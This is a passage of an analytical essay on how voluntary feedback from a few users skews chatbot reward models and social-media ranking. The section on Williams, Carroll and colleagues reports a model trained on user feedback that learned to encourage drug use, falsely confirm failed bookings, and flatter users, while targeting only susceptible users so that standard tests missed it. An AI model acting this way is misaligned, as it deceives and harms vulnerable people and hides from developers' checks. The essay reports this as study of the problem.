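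Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where people had already been giving them. So training moved the model towards answers that appeal to people who give hearts. Other people may have liked the change too, but a count of hearts can't show that, because over 99.8% of messages got no heart under any version. The drop in helpfulness suggests that the change made answers worse for some users. Han and colleagues warn that the heart model mainly captures positive tone and shouldn't be the only check on a new release.

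This fits the pattern of dominance by intense users, but the published figures don't show how many people gave the hearts or how strongly they felt. A heart at the end of a pleasant chat could reflect only mild feeling.

### Feedback in what people type next

Users also give feedback without pressing anything, for example by replying "that's wrong, try again". In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for such feedback in 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. About 82% of the messages contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. People evidently give feedback more often in conversation than with buttons.

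To find more positive examples, the researchers treated relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. They dropped the messages that remained unclear and kept 186,000 examples, each with a rating from 1 to 4. The resulting reward models did about as well as conventional ones on several standard tests, though clearly worse on one.

They also tested whether the number of people giving feedback matters. They built pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the reward model trained on more users did better at every size. Because both datasets in a pair had the same number of labels, this is the most direct evidence so far that concentrating feedback among fewer users hurts the reward model.

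The result doesn't quite show that a few users' tastes had distorted the smaller group's model. Ten times as many users also ask more varied questions, and a model trained on more kinds of question should do better whatever the users' tastes are. The test set covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and much of it has answers that are plainly right or wrong. Peng and colleagues could separate the two explanations by matching the topics in both datasets and checking how well each model predicts the choices of users outside its training data.

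A second experiment shows that correcting a small number of labels can change a model's behaviour. People often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers corrected about 572 ratings that reflected such complaints, or 0.3% of the dataset. On test prompts where refusing was right, the smaller of their two reward models preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it. But the correction also reduced the share of harmless prompts on which the model preferred a helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

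Those few labels presumably mattered so much because little else in the data concerned refusals. They also reflect a selection effect, because only the person who made a request can react to its refusal, and that person wanted the answer. People who would be glad that a chatbot refuses to explain how to hurt them aren't in the conversation to say so. The users who complained could therefore supply almost all the feedback on refusals without being intense or unusually active.

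### Correcting for who responds

A developer who knows how likely each kind of user is to respond can apply a standard correction called inverse-probability weighting, which weights each label by one divided by the probability that the user would give one. In the example with 1,000 users, labels from the group that responds 20% of the time get a weight of 5, and labels from the group that responds 1% of the time get a weight of 100. The 20 labels from the first group then count as 100 and the 9 from the second as 900, which restores the true proportions.

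The drawback is that nine people now represent 900. The effective number of raters, by the measure used earlier for Anthropic's dataset, falls from 29 to about 11. If two or three of the nine are unusual, the result will be too.

The method also assumes that, within each group, people's opinion of an answer doesn't affect whether they rate it. Suppose 1,000 answers get 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Perhaps people liked 400 of the answers and rated 5% of them, along with 5% of the 600 they disliked. Or perhaps they liked 800 and rated 2.5% of those, along with 15% of the 200 they disliked. Both cases produce the same ratings, but satisfaction is 40% in the first and 80% in the second.

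To choose between them, a developer needs to know κ, the response rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users. If q is the share of answers that people liked, then

q / (1 − q) = κ × (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down)

With κ = 1 this gives 40%, and with κ = 6 it gives 80%. Nothing in the clicks themselves reveals κ.

Morandi and Viswanathan propose a Bayesian method, which starts from a rough assumption and adjusts it using the data. It sorts conversations by topic and assumes that satisfied users click about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click. Both figures can vary by topic, and estimates for topics with few clicks also draw on data from the other topics. The method then weights each topic by its share of all conversations, so that topics that attract many complaints don't count for more than their size.

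They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored every answer. They counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, simulated which users would have clicked, and hid all the other scores. In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, depending on the topic.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% |
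| Average of the clicks | 26.2% |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% |
| Bayesian method | 54.8% |

Across the strengths of bias tested, the Bayesian estimate was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, while the plain average of the clicks was off by 2.5 to 43 points. (The abstract gives 25 instead of 2.5, which doesn't match the paper's results.) The plain average did best when satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often. In that case, inverse-probability weighting was nearly exact, while the Bayesian method missed by 12.5 points because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

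An error of 4 to 13 points is a large improvement on 43, but the selection was simulated under conditions that suited the method. The assumed κ of 2.5 is close to the simulator's typical value of about 3.2 in the main test. The simulated users never clicked the wrong button. They also responded to 16.7% of answers, several times the rates the paper gives for real products.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can set κ from its own dashboard by assuming that about half of its answers are good. They argue that this isn't circular because the assumption is loose. But if a company sees twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up, κ is 0.9 if 30% of its answers are good and 4.7 if 70% are. These values would lead to very different corrections, so the developer is still partly guessing the answer. For a signal like Meta's hearts, where pleased users respond and displeased users can't, the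 default assumption would lead to a correction in the wrong direction.

The method also estimates the average quality of the answers as if everyone had the same standard. If some users want bullet points and others want paragraphs, it can't show which group is missing from the feedback.

Asking users directly avoids much of this selection. Suppose the developer shows all 1,000 users a question, and 60% of the strongly interested group answers along with 30% of the rest. The first group supplies 60 labels and the second 270, so the first group's share falls from 69% to 18%. Asking a random sample of users would give the same proportions with fewer interruptions. Some selection remains because people can still ignore the question, but the developer knows who was asked and can follow up with those who didn't answer.

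ChatGPT occasionally does something similar by showing a user two answers and asking which is better (Cai and Li, 2025, *Users as Annotators*). Someone in a hurry may click on either answer just to move on. Cai and Li treat such users much like the rushed annotators described earlier, as people who pick at random part of the time. If 90% of attentive people would choose one answer, someone who pays attention to only a fifth of the comparisons picks it just 58% of the time. Prompting therefore brings in lukewarm users, but some of them choose almost at random, so a minority with firm preferences regains some of the influence it lost to them.

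Their remedy is to take the two answers from different models, one of which is known to be better. If attentive users pick the better model's answer 70% of the time, then someone whose choices split evenly is probably clicking at random, and the developer leaves that person's labels out of training. This method doesn't require repeated questions, which helps in a product where people ask whatever they like. But like weighting by agreement, it can penalise careful readers with unusual tastes, and removing their labels would reintroduce selection, this time by the developer.

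### When a model treats a few users differently

In the cases so far, everyone has received answers from a model with a single set of preferences, but a chatbot can also learn to answer different people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a small group of users rewards harmful answers.

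They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and judged each conversation from the user's point of view. Especially good or bad conversations got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, training made the first kind more likely and the second less, and the cycle repeated with the updated model. There were four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as drug use and liked being encouraged.
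- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that and disliked hearing about errors.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure about trying something harmful, and rated the chatbot well if they tried it and enjoyed it.
- In political conversations, users liked agreement.

At first, all the simulated users in each setting gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. The model had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well at the start in most settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The model encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of choices users were considering, and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

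Most people seeking help with an addiction don't want a chatbot to encourage it, so the researchers made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement while the rest preferred sound advice. The model could see a short description of each user's character, much as a chatbot with a memory might know something about the person. The descriptions portrayed the users who rewarded encouragement, the susceptible ones, as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave properly with everybody else. The result didn't depend on the exact wording of the descriptions, and it held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

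The 2% do influence the model in this way, and the result could be disastrous for them, but they don't dominate other users. Suppose every reply earns one point if the user likes it and loses one if not, that susceptible users like only the harmful reply, and that everyone else likes only the sound one. Giving everyone the harmful reply would average −0.96 points, giving everyone the sound one would average +0.96, and giving each group the reply it likes would average +1. If everyone had to get the same reply, the 2% would be outvoted. They change the model only because it can distinguish them from other users, and their labels alter the score of a harmful reply to someone like them.

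GPT-4o's flattery was different in this respect. It reached plenty of people who disliked it, including the ones who complained loudest. (OpenAI did say that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.)

The targeting makes the problem harder to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model, presumably because nothing in the tests resembled a susceptible user.

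Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. First, they mixed ordinary safety training data into every round. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with written principles, one with a five-point harm scale, and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was reliably best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

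These experiments used only simulated users, and the descriptions gave the model a clearer clue than most conversations would. The researchers reply that only a small fraction of real users would need to behave like the simulated ones. That is a reasonable answer about the share of users, but it doesn't address how well a model could identify them.

If the clues are unreliable, training may not favour targeting. Suppose 5% of ordinary users also seem dependent. They would outnumber the susceptible users in that group by more than two to one, and with equal response rates their feedback would teach the model to give everyone in the group sound advice. But if susceptible users clicked 20 times as often, as the strongly interested group did in the earlier example, they would supply 89% of the labels from people who seem dependent. Their feedback would then dominate, though only within that group,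 and the model would learn to encourage harmful behaviour in everyone in it, including the roughly 71% who would have preferred sound advice.

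## Twitter and Facebook: ranking systems trained on clicks, likes and shares

Social media feeds also learn from voluntary reactions, and critics make two complaints that are easy to confuse. One is that a few very active people supply most of the data, so everyone's feed reflects those people's tastes. The other is that each person's feed reflects their impulses more than their considered preferences. For example, someone may reply to every infuriating post about parking and still wish the feed had fewer of them. If all users did this equally often, no one would dominate, but the feeds would still fill up with posts about parking, and giving heavy users less weight wouldn't change that.

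### Facebook's most active 3%

*Facebook Has a Superuser-Supremacy Problem* (Hindman, Lubin and Davis, 2022) described the public activity of 52 million users on the 500 US Facebook pages with the most engagement. The most active 1% of accounts produced 35% of all interactions and the most active 3% produced 52%, according to passages from the article on Hypothesis (2022), a web annotation site. On average, an account in the top 1% therefore interacted about 70 times as often as one in the bottom 97%.

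Those shares imply at most about 3.7 million effective raters. That is a small fraction of 52 million, but it is large enough that chance hardly matters, unlike in Anthropic's dataset, where the figure was at most about 31. Facebook's heavy users can therefore distort what a ranking system learns only if their tastes differ systematically from everyone else's.

Hindman and his co-authors thought heavy users behave worse than others. They took the 300 most active users from a random sample of 30,000, and 219 of them had posted at least 25 public comments in two months. Of these, 68% had spread misinformation, posted spam, or written abusive or bigoted comments. This would show that heavy users behave worse only if the same check found less of this behavior among people who comment less. The research had not been peer reviewed when the article appeared.

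*How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook* argues that the most active users decide what others see, because Facebook gave posts points for the engagement they attracted. Some accounts wrote "yes" under post after post, and each comment added to the post's points. Quay reports that Facebook replied that it ranks posts by what it predicts each person wants to see, not by what the most active users do. The study counted interactions and didn't test the ranking system, so it can't settle this dispute.

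### Writing posts and training the ranking system

Most research on very active users concerns the people who write posts. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a 2025 review by Oswald, Schulz and three colleagues, finds that across platforms and cultures a small minority produces most of the political content, while most users read without writing anything. Readers and researchers can then mistake what they see for public opinion. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) reports that one remedy the reviewers propose is to show how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it.

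But the ranking systems learn from how people react to posts, and people who never post still react. X's model, for example, predicts whether a user will click on a post, enlarge a photo, watch a video or linger, so even people who only read supply training labels. Where such signals count, the training data are probably less concentrated among a few users than the posts are. The Facebook figures come closer to measuring feedback because they include likes, but they leave out clicks and viewing time.

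Counting the likes people receive can also mislead, because it doesn't show who gave them. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) measured how many posts people on X, YouTube and Gab made in each five-day window and how many likes and comments those posts received. Both were very unequal across users, and the inequality was fairly stable over time. A few authors therefore get most of the attention, but their likes could come from people who rarely like anything or from people who like everything.

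The best experimental evidence on why some people take part more than others also concerns writing comments. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on Reddit and randomly assigned them to six private communities. Over four weeks in 2024, the researchers posted prompts on 20 political issues and surveyed the participants every week. 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, an average of 17.6 each, and the most active person wrote 114. Commenting was far less lopsided than on Facebook. The average and spread of comments per person give an effective number of about 150 commenters.

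People who found the discussions toxic, polarised or disrespectful were more likely to stay silent. But among those who commented, people with these impressions wrote more. So did men, people with a strong interest in politics, and people who felt their views were far from the group's.

This is some evidence that people who care more about the issues are also more active, at least if interest in politics is a sign of caring. The impressions of toxicity are harder to interpret because they come from surveys during the experiment, and people who argue a lot may run into more hostility because of it. Political interest doesn't have this problem because the researchers measured it beforehand.

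The researchers also tried to even out participation. In two communities they paid people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, up to $40. In another two they reminded people to stay civil and switched on Reddit's stricter filters. The last two served as a comparison. Payment made participation somewhat more equal, while the reminders had no detectable effect. With only two communities in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and there was little incivility to reduce. Oswald and colleagues suggest that platforms could also cap how often one person comments. A cap would limit how much frequent commenters write but, unlike payment, wouldn't bring in people who would otherwise write nothing.

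Feedback can shape a discussion even without a ranking system. In one experiment, participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes tended to comment more the next day. If a few people cast most of the votes, they could influence who keeps commenting. The experiment doesn't show whether that happened, because the analysis counted the votes people received, not the votes they cast.

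### What 100 times as many interactions does to the loss

A common method for training recommendation systems, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, turns each interaction into a set of comparisons. It assumes that a user prefers every item they interacted with to every item they didn't:

loss = −Σ_u Σ_i Σ_j log σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j))

Here u runs over users, i over the items user u interacted with, and j over the items user u didn't. The predicted score of item i for user u is s(u, i). Each term looks like the reward model's loss, except that the scores are specific to one user.

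A user who interacted with d of m items contributes d × (m − d) terms. On a site with a million items, a user with 10 interactions contributes about 10 million terms and a user with 1,000 contributes 999 million, so 100 times the interactions gives almost exactly 100 times the weight.

Developers can change this. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, give each user a total weight proportional to d^α:

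| α | Weight of a user with 100 times the interactions | Weight of the top 3%, with activity spread as on the Facebook pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 52% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | about 15% |
| 0 | the same | 3% |

(The last column treats everyone in the top 1%, the next 2% and the bottom 97% as equally active within their band.)

Setting α to 0 is called per-user normalization. LightGCN, a recommendation model common in research, does this by drawing the same number of training examples for each user.

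A ranking system can be fitted to the typical interaction, by counting every interaction equally, or to the typical user, by counting every user equally. Weighting users equally isn't obviously fairer, because someone who opens an app forty times a day sees far more of its recommendations than someone who opens it once a month, and may have more to lose if they are bad.

### How one person's likes reach someone else's feed

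Heavy users have more weight in the loss, but because scores are personalized, their likes affect other people's scores only through the parts of the model that users share.

In a simple recommendation model, each user and each post has a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model scores a post for a user by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. When someone likes a post, training moves the post's vector toward that person's vector. If a heavy user's vector is (1, 0), their like raises the post's score for a user at (0.8, 0.6) by 80% as much as for the heavy user. It doesn't change the score for a user at (0, 1), and it lowers the score for a user at (−1, 0). Heavy users therefore mainly affect people whom the model places near them.

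Popularity counts can affect what every user sees. Suppose the top 3% on Facebook like only post A, the other 97% like only post B, and each group gives the same share of likes as in the study. Post A would get 52% of the likes. New users would see A first, even though almost everyone prefers B, because the system has little other information about them. Someone with a long history might still see B, because the system can predict that person's reaction directly.

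So Facebook could be predicting what each person wants, as it said, while basing those predictions partly on what its most active users do. The company could measure this effect by retraining its system with equal weight for every user and checking how much the feeds of less active users change, but outsiders can't run that test.

X's feed works in broadly the same way, according to its public description from May 2026. To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, the system compares user vectors with post vectors, much as in the example above. X says it has removed every hand-designed feature from the system, but the same release added a component that looks up how much engagement each post has received. X doesn't explain there what the counts are for, so it's unclear whether popularity affects the ranking directly.

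In the code Twitter published in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. One such reply was therefore worth 150 likes. These weights apply to the predicted reactions of the person reading the feed, so large weights on replies mostly change the feeds of people who reply. For someone who never replies, the predicted chance of a reply should be close to zero for every post, and the order depends on other signals. This gives people who argue online less of an advantage than the ratio may suggest.

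### When heavy users help other people

Giving heavy users less weight can also make recommendations worse for everyone else. Liu, Weis and colleagues studied three public datasets of location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. They split users at the median by activity and by the popularity of the items they chose. Active users with niche tastes made up about a quarter of all users and accounted for 38% to 45% of the interactions.

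To see whose data helped most, the researchers trained a model on a random fifth of the users, then added people from one group at a time. They measured recall for the original users only. Recall is the share of a user's held-out items that appeared among the recommendations. In all three datasets, adding active users with niche tastes raised overall recall the most. The number of interactions can't easily explain this, because active users with mainstream tastes had nearly as many each but helped less. Perhaps niche users connect items that the model would otherwise have little data on.

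The researchers then gave extra weight to active users and to less popular items, using validation data to choose the amounts. This raised recall by an average of 20% in a simple model and 1.2% in LightGCN, compared with weighting all users equally.

The paper presents this as benefiting mainstream users too. It reports recall for all users and for niche users, who make up half of the total, so recall for the mainstream half can be calculated from those two figures. By that calculation, mainstream users did better in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and slightly worse with LightGCN on the check-in data.

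However, the extra weight on active users didn't produce all of these gains. On the check-in data, recall in the simple model rose by 23% even though the procedure set α to 0, which gives active users no extra weight. On the business reviews, weighting only by item popularity did slightly better than the full method in the simple model. The chosen α was strictly between 0 and 1 in four of the six cases (the paper reports five), so the results support a compromise more than counting every interaction.

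Political arguments are also very different from book reviews. Someone who reads hundreds of obscure novels may help other readers find books they like, but the same mechanism could let someone who leaves hundreds of angry comments help the system find more posts that make people angry.

A minority's tastes may also need extra weight just for the system to learn them at all. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study a system that sees only some of its users' preferences and keeps only the strongest patterns in them. As an illustration, suppose 80 people like ten popular books and 20 people like ten others. The strength of each pattern (its singular value) is

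rating × √(number of people × number of books)

If everyone rates their favourites 1, the majority's pattern has a strength of 28.3 and the minority's 14.1. A system with room for one pattern keeps the majority's and learns nothing about what the minority likes. In the paper's model, the minority then gets popular books too.

Now suppose the 20 interact with their books so much that the system records a rating of 3. Their pattern then has a strength of 42.4, so the system keeps it and drops the majority's, even though the 20 are only a fifth of the users. Real systems can keep many patterns, so both groups' tastes would usually survive, but a small group's pattern can still fall below the cutoff.

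The paper proposes that mainstream users help the minority by deliberately interacting with a niche item. If enough of them do, they can raise the minority's pattern above the cutoff, as long as they don't do it so much that they get niche recommendations themselves. The researchers simulated this with data from the book site Goodreads and a small language model that recommends books. They had 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books each add one of ten little-read books, plus between one and seven earlier books by the same authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

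Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. A campaign of this kind adds interactions that don't reveal the participants' own tastes, and the system can't easily distinguish them from ordinary ones. The researchers note that bots and organised negative reviews could work in the same way.

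### The Twitter audit: what people react to and what they want

The complaint about impulses needs different evidence. The most careful study is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), a preregistered audit of Twitter from February 2023, before it was renamed X. The researchers recruited 806 US users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's ranked feed while an overlay hid them from view. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

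The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, so 0.5 would be half the typical spread between tweets.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
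| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% contained hostility toward a political group, compared with 38%. Labels from GPT-4 gave similar results, so the findings don't depend only on how participants interpreted the tweets.

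People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, which gives the complaint little support. It has more support for political tweets, which people liked less when the ranking system had chosen them. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so spending more time there didn't mean that people valued the political tweets more.

Impulse may not be the whole explanation, though. The chronological feed contained only tweets from accounts people followed, while the ranked feed could also include others. People might have rated the ranked feed's political tweets lower partly because they came from accounts they didn't follow.

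Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by the person's stated preferences. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranked feed.

Most of the drop in partisan content, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The engagement-ranked feed had shown people more tweets from their opponents than the chronological one did (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%). Ranking by what people say they want could therefore give them a calmer feed with fewer opposing views.

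Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility avoided much of this problem. With only three possible scores, ties were common, so this rule could remove many hostile tweets without overriding anyone's stated preference. It's uncertain how either version would perform on a real platform, which has thousands of posts to choose from and rarely knows what users think of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

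The audit compared two feeds for the same person, and its main results are averages over all participants rather than comparisons between active and inactive ones, so they don't show whether heavy users dominate what the ranking model learns. The same averages could arise if all users clicked equally often and reacted most to angry posts, or if most users ignored angry posts but a very active minority who reacted to them supplied much of the shared model's training data. All participants reported using Twitter at least a few times a week, so the lightest users were missing.

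A follow-up could separate the two explanations by recording how often each participant reacts to posts and which kinds they react to. If the ranked feed showed light users angry posts they didn't want or react to, other people's behaviour would be the likely cause. If it showed angry posts mainly to people who had reacted to such posts before, their own impulses would explain most of the effect.

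### Equal weights and bridging

Per-user normalization would address the influence of heavy users, but there is no public evidence that X uses it. The company's May 2026 description doesn't mention weighting training examples by user. This omission is only weak evidence that X doesn't do it, because the published code runs an already trained model and any weighting could have happened earlier. The description may also be out of date, since Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that X released newer code in August.

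Another approach, bridging-based ranking, rewards posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose two political groups of equal size see two posts. Post A appeals to 80% of one group and 5% of the other, and post B appeals to 40% of each. Post A has the higher average, 42.5% against 40%. A simple bridging rule would score each post by its approval in the less enthusiastic group, so B would rank first, with 40% against 5%. Stronger feeling for A in the first group would not raise its score unless more of the second group also approved.

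X introduced a form of bridging for Community Notes, the user-written corrections that appear under some posts. A note needs support from people whose past ratings have tended to disagree. The description of the main feed includes no such rule.

Bridging could reduce the hostility that the Twitter audit found, because few people approve of insults aimed at their own side. It could also give a low rank to posts that matter a great deal to a small group but don't interest others, such as news about a rare disease. It limits the influence of heavy users only if the platform counts the people who approve on each side, rather than their likes. If it counts likes, the most active users on each side will still outweigh the rest, and a post could appear to have broad support when only the heavy users on both sides liked it.
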